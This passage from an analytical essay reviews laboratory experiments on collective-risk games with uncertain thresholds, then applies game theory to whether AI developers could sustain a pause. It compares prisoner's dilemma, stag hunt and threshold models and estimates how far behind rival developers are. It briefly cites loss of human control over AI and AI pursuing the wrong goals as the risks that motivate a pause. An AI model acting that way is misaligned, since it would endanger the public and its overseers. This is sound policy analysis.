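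Proposals also had less influence. The best total for a group facing an uncertain threshold was 200, which would have removed all risk, but only 29% of students in the third condition proposed it. Many thought a lower figure would be more believable and so more likely to persuade the others.

### How narrow the range has to be

Suppose a group has already bought 150 chips and the threshold may be anywhere from 100 to 200. One more chip lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each student. Every chip also pays each student €0.05, so a student who buys an expensive chip for €1 gets back only €0.20, while the ten students together get back €2. The group therefore does best if everyone buys every chip, but each student does best by not buying the expensive ones.

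With a known threshold, the last chip needed decides everything, and whoever withholds it bears the full loss. An uncertain threshold spreads that decisive role thinly over many chips. Let X be the loss, W the width of the range, cB the price of an expensive chip and b the amount each chip pays to every member. Inside the range, one more chip lowers the chance of the loss by 1/W, so buying it is worthwhile if

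X/W + b ≥ cB, or W ≤ X/(cB − b)

With a loss of €15, a price of €1 and a payment of €0.05, the range can be at most 15.8 chips wide. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), called this limit a dividing line and predicted that groups would succeed if the range was no wider than this and fail if it was wider. Hurlstone and colleagues summarise what happened in the five conditions.

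| Possible thresholds | Width | Return to the buyer of a €1 chip | Groups sure to avoid the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | €15.05 for the last chip needed | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 |

The top and bottom rows are probably not new evidence. Their rules and success rates match those of the 2012 experiment, and Hurlstone and colleagues cite both papers for a single pair of figures. If so, only the 30 groups in the three middle rows are new.

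The number of groups reaching complete safety fell from four to none between widths of 10 and 20, as the theory predicts. With only ten groups in each condition, though, a difference that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time. The theory was also less accurate for ranges narrower than the predicted dividing line than for wider ones, since six of the ten groups facing the narrowest range stopped short of complete safety. The ten groups had an average chance of 75% of avoiding the loss, so those six averaged about 58%.

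Barrett told Climate Central that countries will have an incentive to do too little unless uncertainty about the climate threshold falls almost to zero, which it never can. The formula is less strict if the loss is large. With a loss of €150 instead of €15, the dividing line would move to 158, and the whole range from 100 to 200 would lie inside it. If the threshold is most likely to be near the middle of the range, the chips that move a group's total through the middle are also worth more to their buyers than the formula implies.

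### Warnings that arrive partway

A group may learn more about a threshold while it is still deciding how much to do. A fish stock or an ice sheet, for example, can show signs of strain before it collapses. Hurlstone and colleagues tested such warnings in their ten-round game, in which missing the threshold costs players 90% of the money they have left. Some groups knew the threshold was $120. For another 30 groups, it could be any amount from $0 to $240. After the fifth round, ten of these 30 groups unexpectedly learned that it lay between $84 and $156, and another ten unexpectedly learned that it lay between $108 and $132.

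| What players knew | Average total | Groups that gave at least $120 | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 | $119 | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 3 of 10 | 42% |
| Narrowed to $84 to $156 | $109 | 4 of 10 | 38% |
| Narrowed to $108 to $132 | $124 | 7 of 10 | 61% |

Of the two warnings, only the narrower one significantly raised contributions in the last five rounds. The effect on success is harder to judge, because neither the rise from three groups to seven nor the rise from 42% to 61% is statistically significant, although a test with more groups might have settled the matter. The figures in the last column also depend on the range of possible thresholds as well as on the players' behaviour. Groups with the wider warning gave slightly more than groups without one but had a lower chance of escaping the loss, because the warning had ruled out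 the low thresholds that a group giving little could have met.

After the narrower warning, a group had to give $132, or $22 per player, to be certain of success, and only two of the ten groups gave that much. The incentives help explain why. Suppose a player has $20 left and the range is $24 wide. Giving another dollar raises the chance of success by one in 24, which is worth about $0.75 to that player. Keeping the dollar is worth $1 if the group succeeds and $0.10 if it fails, so giving is worthwhile only until success becomes fairly likely. Hurlstone and colleagues calculate that self-interested players would stop at about $125, very close to what the groups gave, with a 70% chance of success. After the wider warning, such players would stop at about $99, with a 21% chance.

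Hurlstone and colleagues conclude that uncertainty may have to fall to somewhere between 30% and 10% of the threshold before groups respond, but these percentages do not carry over well from one game to another. Their narrower range extends 10% either side of $120. The range from 135 to 165 chips also extends 10% either side of its midpoint, yet no group was sure of safety there. The range from 145 to 155 chips extends only about 3%. Whether a range is narrow depends on what the players stand to lose and what they give up by holding back.

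The groups that never got a warning also did far better than those facing a threshold of 100 to 200 chips, whose chances were close to zero. Hurlstone and colleagues suggest that playing over several rounds softens the effect of uncertainty. But much of the gap comes from where the ranges begin. In the chip game, the first 100 chips did not improve a group's chance of success. When the threshold may be as low as $0, every dollar improves it, and $101 out of a possible $240 gives a 42% chance.

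Free-riding alone does not explain the 42%. To be certain of success, the players would have had to contribute every dollar they had, leaving them nothing to protect. The total that maximised a group's expected earnings was about $107, which gave a 44% chance of success, and the groups came close to it on average. The uncertainty still reduced the most each player could expect to earn from $20, when the target was known, to about $11. By contrast, chip buyers facing a threshold between 100 and 200 bought 77 chips when 200 would have been best for them.

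Hurlstone and colleagues point out that a warning may also come too late. The surest way to locate a threshold is to get close to it, and by then a group may be unable to stop.

### When even the odds are unknown

In *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014) did not even tell some groups how likely each possible threshold was. They ran the same ten-round game, without warnings, with 30 groups of students. Ten groups had a known target of €120. For the other 20, the threshold was one of 13 amounts from €0 to €240, which a volunteer drew from a bag of 52 balls after the game.

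Half of these 20 groups knew that the bag held four balls for each amount. For the other half, a student who did not know the purpose of the task chose the number of balls for each amount, and neither the players nor the experimenters knew the mixture.

| What players knew | Average total | Lowest and highest totals | Groups that gave at least €100 | Groups that gave at least €120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
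| Threshold | €121 | €120 and €126 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Odds only | €101 | €58 and €122 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Neither | €83 | €26 and €118 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the threshold clearly reduced contributions, whether or not players knew the odds. Dannenberg and colleagues call the effect of unknown odds "particularly severe", but the evidence that unknown odds reduced contributions more than known odds is weaker. That difference is not statistically significant once their analysis controls for what each group proposed and gave at the start.

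How a group began mattered more when the threshold was uncertain. Groups that started slowly gave more later and caught up if they knew the target, but tended to stay slow if they didn't. The group that gave least, €26, had put in €6 in the first round, while the most generous group with unknown odds had put in €14 and gave €118 in total. Opening proposals predicted what groups went on to give much less well than first-round contributions did, and with unknown odds the relationship was not significant.

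Afterwards, 40% of the players facing unknown odds said they had given less than planned because the others gave little, compared with 25% of those facing known odds and 3% of those with a known threshold. Dannenberg and colleagues interpret early contributions as a credible signal because, unlike proposals, they cost money. Early giving may accompany success without causing it, as with a known target, but the players' answers suggest that at least some were reacting to one another.

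### An uncertain threshold or none at all

Many harms build up gradually and have no threshold. *Negotiating to Avoid "Gradual" versus "Dangerous" Climate Change* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tests whether people respond more to the prospect of an uncertain catastrophe than to gradual damage. Another 100 students played the chip game without the €15 loss, though each chip still paid €0.05 to every member. The paper compares these ten groups with the earlier ones that had faced a threshold of 150 or one somewhere between 100 and 200.

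Groups with no threshold bought 49 chips on average and groups with a very uncertain one bought 77, a statistically significant difference, though self-interested players would buy none in either case. A quarter of the students facing an uncertain threshold bought some expensive chips. Barrett and Dannenberg infer that talk of "dangerous" climate change has probably led countries to cut emissions somewhat more than talk of gradual warming would have.

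The extra restraint did little to help the groups. Nine of the ten groups with an uncertain threshold still bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding the loss. The uncertain-threshold groups bought only 39% of the chips that would have served them best, while the groups without a threshold bought 49% of theirs.

### Paying to find out

Uncertainty about the number of players who must act, k, weakens restraint in the same way. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues, 2026) shows that if k is equally likely to be any number from 0 to n, the number of players, then each player is pivotal with probability 1/(n + 1), whatever the others do. With five players, that probability is about 0.17. If the benefit is 1 and holding back costs 0.2, the expected gain from holding back is less than its cost, so racing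 is always the better choice. If the same players know that k is 3, there is an equilibrium in which each holds back with probability 0.76.

In one model, players in groups of eight can pay to learn the threshold, k, before they choose whether to contribute, and strategies with higher payoffs spread through the population. When the information cost a tenth as much as contributing, groups that could buy it succeeded more often than groups that could not, at nearly every level of risk. When it cost as much as contributing, they succeeded less often.

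Information is never worth more to a player than the cost of contributing. A player who knows nothing can contribute every time and never miss an occasion when it matters. Knowing k can therefore only save this player the contributions that would have been wasted.

If buyers share what they learn with their group, cooperation emerges at lower levels of risk. But only one member needs to buy the information, so buying it is itself a volunteer's dilemma. Sharing also exposes groups to false reports. When some members of a network always announced that no contributions were needed, success fell, especially if those members had many connections. The fall was smaller where more players had bought accurate information themselves, and success recovered after the false sources disappeared.

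The model's informed players only compare k with a fixed number, four, and ignore whether their own contribution is likely to be pivotal. Real people might use the information better. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Xu and Stangenberg in which groups reached an uncertain threshold more often when members could pay to learn it, and more often still when others could see who had paid.

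### Rules that make joining worthwhile

Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that science can narrow the uncertainty about the climate threshold enough. They advise negotiators to focus less on agreeing a collective target and more on rules that give each country its own reason to take part. Their main example is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to phase out the chlorofluorocarbons that were destroying the ozone layer. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. A country that expects the others to join will want to join too if it would lose more from these restrictions than it would gain by free-riding.

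The chip game shows how such a rule would work. Suppose the threshold lies between 100 and 200 and each of the ten students has bought all 20 chips. A student who gave up the ten expensive chips would save €10 and lose €2 in expected benefits, a net gain of €8. A penalty of more than €8 for buying fewer than 20 chips would therefore make full restraint an equilibrium, wherever in that range the threshold lay. Players would not have to guess the threshold, because the penalty would depend only on how many chips each of them bought.

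Technical standards can have a similar effect when each country gains more from adopting a standard as more countries adopt it. Barrett and Dannenberg credit this for the success of MARPOL, a treaty on pollution from ships, in limiting the oil that tankers release into the sea. They argue that the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases had no comparable rule and could not get the United States to join or keep Canada from leaving.

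None of these experiments tested a trade restriction. The closest laboratory evidence is discouraging, because the team fines in Milinski and Marotzke's experiment hardly changed contributions. Those fines fell on a whole team, much as a trade restriction falls on a whole country. But they followed a vote, whereas under the rule Barrett and Dannenberg have in mind, countries would know in advance exactly what penalty they would face for staying out.

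A trade restriction also has a threshold. A country loses very little if only one or two small members shut it out, so the restriction works only after enough important trading partners have joined. Those members must also be willing to give up some trade. That was easier with chlorofluorocarbons, which were used in a limited range of products such as refrigerators and spray cans, than it would be with fossil fuels, which are used to make almost everything that countries sell one another. Barrett and Dannenberg accept that climate change is the harder problem, and claim only that rules of this kind would work better than relying on fear of crossing the climate threshold alone.

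## Does a pause among AI developers have the payoffs of these games?

The players in a pause among AI developers might be companies or governments. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two companies but say their reasoning may also fit competition between the United States and China. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, counts companies, universities, governments and open-source communities all as players, but concedes that one set of payoffs may not fit them all.

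A developer's loss from pausing depends on what its rivals do. If it stops training new models, it can still sell its existing ones, but it loses the extra income that better models would have brought and falls behind any rival that keeps training. If every rival pauses too, nobody falls behind. In the five-company example, by contrast, a company that paused gave up 0.2 whatever the others did.

A pause would aim to avert a disaster that would hit careful and careless developers alike, such as humans losing control of a very capable AI system. In the climate games, experimenters told players the probability of the loss. Nobody knows that probability for AI, and disagreement about it often leads people to disagree about which game the developers are playing.

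### A prize for racing

A free-rider in the climate game keeps the money it did not give, and that sum is the same however many others give. A developer that races while others hold back may gain much more, and its gain grows with the number of rivals that pause. It can take their customers, hire their researchers and build a lead that they cannot close later.

Suppose a developer is pivotal. Let W now stand for what mutual restraint is worth to it (and no longer for the width of a range), and let t be the extra it gets by racing. If it holds back, it has W. If it races, it has W + t but loses everything with probability r. Holding back is at least as good if

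W ≥ (1 − r)(W + t), or r ≥ t/(W + t)

In the climate game, a player who gives an equal share keeps €20, and one who gives nothing has €20 more at stake, so W and t are both 20. The condition then gives 50%, the break-even risk found earlier.

Now suppose t grows with m, the number of rivals that hold back. In an illustrative case with five developers, W is 1 and racing brings an extra 0.25 for each restrained rival. A pivotal developer has k − 1 restrained rivals, so the risk needed to justify restraint rises with the threshold k.

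| Threshold k | Restrained rivals m | Prize t | Lowest r at which a pivotal developer holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.50 | 33% |
| 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 43% |
| 5 | 4 | 1.00 | 50% |

In the standard k-of-n game, a high threshold helped players who trusted one another. With a prize of this kind, a high threshold also makes it more tempting for the last developer needed to keep going, because more of its rivals are pausing, and trust doesn't remove that temptation.

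The prize does further damage when a developer is not pivotal. Suppose three of the five must hold back and the risk is 60% if fewer do. If racing always brought an extra 0.2, each developer would hold back with probability 0.70 in the best symmetric equilibrium, and the group would succeed 84% of the time. If it brings 0.25 per restrained rival, these figures fall to 0.30 and 16%. A developer that expects three rivals to hold back now gains 0.75 by racing instead of 0.2. (Both calculations assume that a developer that holds back has 1 unless disaster strikes, even if its rivals race.)

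Three named developers could still keep a pause going, since each would be pivotal and 60% is well above 33%. But each would get a payoff of 1 while the two outsiders each got 1.75, so agreeing on which three should pause would be harder than in the original example, where the payoffs were 0.8 and 1.

The condition also assumes that restraint removes the danger entirely. If a 10% risk remained during the pause, a pivotal developer with a prize of 0.5 would hold back only if racing raised the risk to at least 40%, instead of 33%.

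The severity of the disaster matters even more. The formula treats it as the loss of everything the developer has, as a company that cares only about profit would. The people who run a company may also care about the deaths a disaster could cause. If they count those deaths as a further loss of 10, ten times the value of mutual restraint, a risk of about 4% is enough.

### Two companies that can watch each other

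In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a standstill to full speed. Safety research advances at a constant rate g, slower than full speed. A disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits becomes possible once the more advanced company gets ahead of that research. To "pace" is to develop no faster than safety research advances, which carries no risk in the model.

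A company's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate β. A company that paces while its rival races gives up (1 − g)α. If both pace, each gives up only (1 − g)(α − β), because its rival's slower progress does it less harm. Fudenberg and Koh compare both losses with the danger of racing, which they express as a constant chance of disaster per unit of time.

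| Danger of racing | What the companies can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| Between the two sacrifices | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not all-out racing |

In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, which puts the cut-offs at 0.5 and 1. The danger is 0.9, which lies between them, so both outcomes are possible. Relative to their current profits, two companies that start level would get 0.40 each by pacing together and 0.34 each by racing. If a company with a small lead slows down while its rival is determined to race, it gets 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once. Neither company wants to be the only one that slows down, though the difference is tiny.

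This is a stag hunt, and no part of the table is a prisoner's dilemma. Below the lower cut-off, both companies earn more by racing together than by pacing together, even allowing for the disaster. Above it, both prefer to pace and can sustain it, because each sees at once if the other speeds up and can respond. The companies in the model care only about profit, so below the lower cut-off the race they both prefer may endanger the public. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if the companies also counted the harm to everyone else.

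The result changes if companies can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a model and releasing it, during which the rival sees nothing. In the middle range, if the danger can never exceed the upper cut-off, companies can keep pacing only if the delay is short. With the figures above and a constant danger of 0.9, pacing fails if a secret burst of work could raise a company's profits by more than about 84% before the rival could release a response. Both companies would then prefer to pace but could not trust each other to do so, as in a prisoner's dilemma. When the danger is above the upper cut-off, the delay does not matter, because a company would rather pace even against a rival that races.

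In the model from *Racing to Ruin*, a company that stops can never start again. The danger comes only from advancing the technology, as if disaster would occur at some unknown level of capability. When this danger is high relative to the profit from further progress, each company wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. If each sees the other's decision immediately, both stop no later than the point at which a company would stop if its rival were not advancing. Fudenberg and Koh say that the argument extends to any number of companies. Each company that stops knows that the rest will see it and have reason to follow, since the last one still advancing would have no active rival to fear.

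That chain breaks if news travels slowly, and there are then equilibria in which neither company ever stops and disaster is certain. It can also break if each company suspects that its rival is the kind that will never stop. When trust is low, two companies that would both like to stop always race to disaster. When trust is moderate, stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria. When trust is high, two rational companies are unlikely to race forever.

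Speeding up detection to an intermediate level can do harm. A developer then loses less by waiting for its rival to stop first, which can destroy the equilibrium in which both stop at once. Even faster detection restores that equilibrium. Battaglini and Palfrey found the same waiting problem among volunteers, but here waiting brings the technology closer to disaster.

### Two states, one of them ahead

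In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) consider two states that each choose once between pausing and racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all economically relevant tasks. A pause here means slower development with full attention to safety, so one of the states still reaches superintelligence. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that ruins both. Roussel and colleagues base this figure on surveys of AI researchers, which they admit are very uncertain.

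A safe win is worth 1. The value of a safe loss depends on how large an advantage the winner gains, and is 0 if the winner takes everything. The harm from a catastrophe can be many times the value of a safe win. Chance also affects who wins, and the more it does, the smaller the edge a racing state has over one that pauses.

For two equally capable states, their formulas give the following cut-offs, in multiples of a safe win.

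| Assumptions | Cost of catastrophe above which a joint pause is an equilibrium | Cost above which pausing is best whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, little left to chance | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes everything, more left to chance | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Winner takes 70%, little left to chance | 0.8 | 5.9 |

On the assumptions in the top row, a state that races against a paused rival raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. If the harm from a catastrophe is below 1.6, that gain is large enough to make the game a prisoner's dilemma. Between 1.6 and 8.9, the game is a stag hunt, which Roussel and colleagues call the world of "trust". Above 8.9, both states pause even without trust. The 8.9 cut-off is so high because a state that pauses alone lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 15% to about 12%, since its racing rival will probably win.

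The fourth of their worlds, "subversion", arises when one state is well ahead. Suppose it would win 88% of the time if both acted alike. On the top-row assumptions, the leader pauses whatever its rival does once the loss from a catastrophe exceeds 1.4, because it will probably win anyway. The trailing state races against a paused leader until the loss reaches 3.6, so between these two values the leader pauses while the other state tries to overtake it.

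Roussel and colleagues argue that a joint moratorium may be closer than people assume, because open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes point to growing concern about losing control of AI. This evidence shows that people see a danger, but not how governments weigh that danger against winning, and this ratio determines which of the four worlds they are in.

### More than two developers

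*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race among any number of teams. Unsafe teams work faster than safe ones but may lose everything they have gained in a setback. Successful behaviour spreads by imitation, as in Santos and Pacheco's model.

When the finish is near and the prize is large, the outcome depends on the risk, the speed gained by cutting corners and the number of teams. Suppose unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast. Below a 33% risk, teams do better on average if all are unsafe, because they all collect their gains sooner. There is no dilemma in this range, which Han and colleagues call the "innovation zone". Above 33%, teams would do better if all were safe, but safe behaviour wins out only if the risk is above 78% with two teams, or above 94% with five.

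The dilemma therefore covers risks from 33% to 78% with two teams, and from 33% to 94% with five. A single unsafe team takes the whole prize, while safe teams share it only if every team is safe. Each added team makes it more likely that at least one will be unsafe. In the basic model, a setback hurts only the unsafe team, but the boundaries for a short race stay the same if it also wipes out the other teams' gains. In a long race, the income earned along the way matters more than the final prize, and safe teams do much better. Han and colleagues also find cases in which the teams would do better if they were less cautious.

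None of these models has a threshold number of developers, short of all of them, whose restraint averts the disaster. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2020) does include such a threshold. In its model, AI researchers in groups of up to 20 decide whether to follow an ethical norm at some cost. If too small a share of the group follows it, everyone loses part of what they have with probability r. This is a collective-risk dilemma applied to AI, and as in other such dilemmas, low costs, high perceived risk and small groups favour cooperation.

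But a researcher who ignores the norm only avoids the burden of following it, so the model leaves out the prize that makes a race different. LaCroix and Mohseni recommend seeking agreement within small, independent groups such as single laboratories. That may work for research ethics, where one group can succeed while another fails, but it would not work for a disaster that one careless group could bring on all the others.

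| Model | Players | How many must hold back to avert the loss | Prize for racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and Koh, stopping for good | 2, with one result for any number | All | Yes |
| Fudenberg and Koh, adjustable speed | 2 | Both | Yes |
| Roussel and colleagues | 2 | Both, to remove the risk entirely | Yes |
| Han and colleagues | Any number | No threshold | Yes |
| LaCroix and Mohseni | Up to 20 per group | A set share of the group | No |

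No published model seems to combine more than two developers, a threshold below the full number and a prize for racing. Roussel and colleagues leave games with more than two players to future work, and expect that adding players would reduce the room for a moratorium. The earlier example with five developers has all three features, but it illustrates the arithmetic and is not a model of the AI industry.

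### Which game is it?

People who think a pause is hopeless usually describe a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, disputes the argument that if we don't build it, they will, and that would be worse. Dasdan gives a fuller version of the argument. A developer that speeds up may capture the whole market if its rivals hold back, and a developer that holds back may drop out of the race for good if its rivals speed up. Speeding up therefore looks best either way, even if holding back together would make everyone safer.

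With two developers, those are the only cases to check. With five, there are also cases in between, which is where a threshold matters. In the original example with k = 3, racing passes both of Dasdan's tests, but a pivotal company still does better to pause. Dasdan acknowledges that with more than two players, comparing universal restraint with universal racing does not establish that racing is always best. Dasdan argues that AI development plausibly meets the conditions for a prisoner's dilemma, but does not claim to have shown it.

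The opposing view is that the game is a stag hunt, which writers on AI often call a trust dilemma. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from two beliefs that might motivate the United States to race: that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that states put their survival first. They argue that if both are true, a race is extremely dangerous, because it raises the risk of war between great powers, loss of control over AI, and damage to liberal democracy. A state that puts survival first would then prefer mutual restraint.

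Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, show how changing a few beliefs turns one game into the other. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the most competent humans at every kind of mental work.) They begin with the payoffs a supporter of racing might have in mind, where only the order of the numbers matters, and revise them in three steps.

| Belief added | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
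|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A race is very dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| A lead may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings gains of its own | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first two rows are prisoner's dilemmas and the last is a stag hunt. In the third row, racing alone is only as good as mutual restraint, but racing is still better against a rival that races. The game therefore becomes a stag hunt only at the last step, where Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum credit mutual restraint with further benefits from deterrence and cooperation. A sceptic can reply that this step assumes states can cooperate, which is the point in dispute.

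In another respect they may understate their case. They lower the payoff for both sides racing but, at that step, leave a lone racer's payoff unchanged. If a single racing state could cause the disaster, the danger would lower that payoff too. The condition r ≥ t/(W + t) includes this effect, because a developer that breaks a pause risks its own prize.

Much of the dispute is about the size of t. Supporters of racing expect the winner to become powerful enough to dominate everyone else. If winning alone were worth ten times as much as mutual restraint, t would be 9 when W is 1, and a pivotal developer would hold back only if disaster were at least 90% likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a lead would last long enough. Rivals can steal a model or train their own models on its answers, and a state that fears domination might sabotage the leader's data centres. Each of these possibilities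 makes t smaller, though the threat of sabotage also creates new dangers.

In other models, too, the type of game depends on the assumptions. According to Dasdan, the model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at the research organisation RAND, is a prisoner's dilemma for some values of its parameters and a coordination game for the rest. Root (2026), also at RAND, finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding dangers that build up over time to the model, such as misuse or AI that pursues the wrong goals, could create conditions for cooperation.

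There may also be no dilemma, because the danger is small or the benefits of speed are large. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, set out this case. Advanced AI could cure diseases and make people richer, and it is better to have these benefits sooner. Safety research may also depend on studying powerful models and using them as researchers, so a pause could slow the research it was meant to allow time for. On this view, W is low because everybody loses by waiting.

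To compare these positions, suppose that when everyone races, each developer has W + b unless disaster strikes, where b is the shared benefit of speed. Racing is then better for everyone if r is below b/(W + b). Again only as an illustration, let W be 1, b be 0.1 and the pivotal developer's prize t be 0.5.

| Belief about r | What follows | Game |
|---|---|---|
| Below 9% | All developers do better if everyone races | No dilemma |
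| 9% to 33% | All prefer mutual restraint, but even a pivotal developer races | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Above 33%, and everyone must hold back | Each holds back if it expects all the others to | Stag hunt |
| Above 33%, and fewer than everyone is enough | Each holds back if it expects to be pivotal | Threshold game |

Two people who agree that r is 20% can still disagree about which game developers are playing. If t is 0.5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If t is 0.2, a pivotal developer will hold back once r reaches 17%, so the game is a stag hunt or a threshold game. If speed is worth an extra 0.3 to everyone, there is no dilemma until r reaches 23%.

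Developers have given some hints about their payoffs. Fudenberg and Koh recount that an interviewer at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer would want to race ahead while the others paused, so these answers fit a stag hunt better. But they are weak evidence, because agreeing to a hypothetical pause does not bind anyone, and most of Barrett and Dannenberg's students broke even explicit pledges when the threshold was uncertain.

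Developers may also hold different beliefs about the risk, in which case they are not all playing the same game. Suppose that three of the five put the risk at 40% and the other two put it at 20%, with the prize growing by 0.25 per restrained rival. If a pause requires three developers, the three worried ones can sustain it by themselves, because each will hold back if it puts the risk above 33%. If it requires four, they need one of the others to join them, and a pivotal developer would hold back only if it put the risk above 43%, which is higher than even the worried developers' estimate.

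## How many AI developers would have to pause?

How many developers would have to pause depends on what the pause is for. If the aim is to delay the first dangerous system, the fastest developer that hasn't paused determines when it arrives, no matter how many others have.

Suppose four AI developers are 1, 2, 4 and 8 months behind a leader. All five advance at the same speed, and the first to reach a certain level of capability will build a dangerous system. If only the leader begins a long pause, the second developer will reach that level first, and the pause will have delayed the dangerous system by one month.

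| Developers that pause | Fastest developer still racing | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| The leader | 1 month behind | 1 month |
| The first two | 2 months behind | 2 months |
| The first three | 4 months behind | 4 months |
| The first four | 8 months behind | 8 months |
| All five | None | The length of the pause |

The benefit rises in steps, so there is no single threshold. It also depends on which developers pause. In the earlier k-of-n games, any three of the five would be enough, but a four-month delay requires the three fastest to pause. If the leader keeps going, the dangerous system will arrive on the same day even if the other four all pause.

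A threshold reappears once the developers fix the length of the pause. They get the full delay only if every developer whose lag is shorter than the pause takes part. In this example, a six-week pause needs the first two developers, a three-month pause the first three, a six-month pause the first four, and a one-year pause all five.

The slowest developer has the least reason to stay in a long pause. Suppose pausing for a year lowers a developer's own payoff by 0.2, and each month of delay raises the payoff of all five developers by 0.06. If the slowest resumes work while the other four hold back, the delay falls from 12 months to 8. It would gain 0.2 by resuming but lose 0.24 from the shorter delay, so it keeps pausing. If a month of delay is worth only 0.04, it would lose just 0.16, so it drops out. The next-slowest developer's pause then adds only four months, also worth 0.16, so it drops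 out too, and the others follow until nobody is pausing. Even at 0.06 a month, everyone racing is also an equilibrium, because a leader that paused alone would give up 0.2 for a single month of delay.

### How close the developers are

The newsletter Interconnects counts four substantial providers of closed models, which customers can use but not download. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

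A more crowded field of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, follows the closed models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis for 1 September, in which the top four models were closed and the next four were open.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap in days, using an Artificial Analysis index designed to compare models over time. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November.

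Other measures give somewhat longer lags. The research group Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own capability index. Mozilla gets about 4.4 months from the length of tasks models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones, but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose data outsiders cannot see. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests may be the better guide. A six-month pause might have to include the makers of open-weight models if the lag is 4 to 6 months, but might not if it is 8 to 10.

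These comparisons cover only published models, and as Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. They also don't show how long a follower would take to catch a leader that had stopped. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that the US leads China by about 4 to 8 months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted, because much of China's progress comes from training on the output of American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. If the followers among the five developers rely on the leader in the same way, a pause by the leader would slow them and gain more time than the table shows. A pause could instead speed up the leader's rivals and gain less time if its researchers and customers moved to them.

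On these figures, a two-month pause might need only the companies with the best closed models, but a pause of much more than a year would also need Chinese developers.

### What the developers stop doing

The table also assumes that a developer makes no progress while it pauses. Anthropic's delay in late 2026 was much narrower. It put off pretraining (the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data) for its next model by at least six weeks, but continued its research.

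Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that delaying a pretraining run while research and development continue postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The estimate comes from the AI Futures Project's simulations of how quickly AI will advance as it takes over more AI research. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low, but even double the estimate would be less than a week.

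The same group modelled waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to help develop the next one. Amodei has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days for the industry, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait.

| Wait before using a new model for AI research | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
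| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are also medians with wide ranges. The lower row assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. The upper row assumes the 14-day wait stays in force as long as AI is speeding up its own development.

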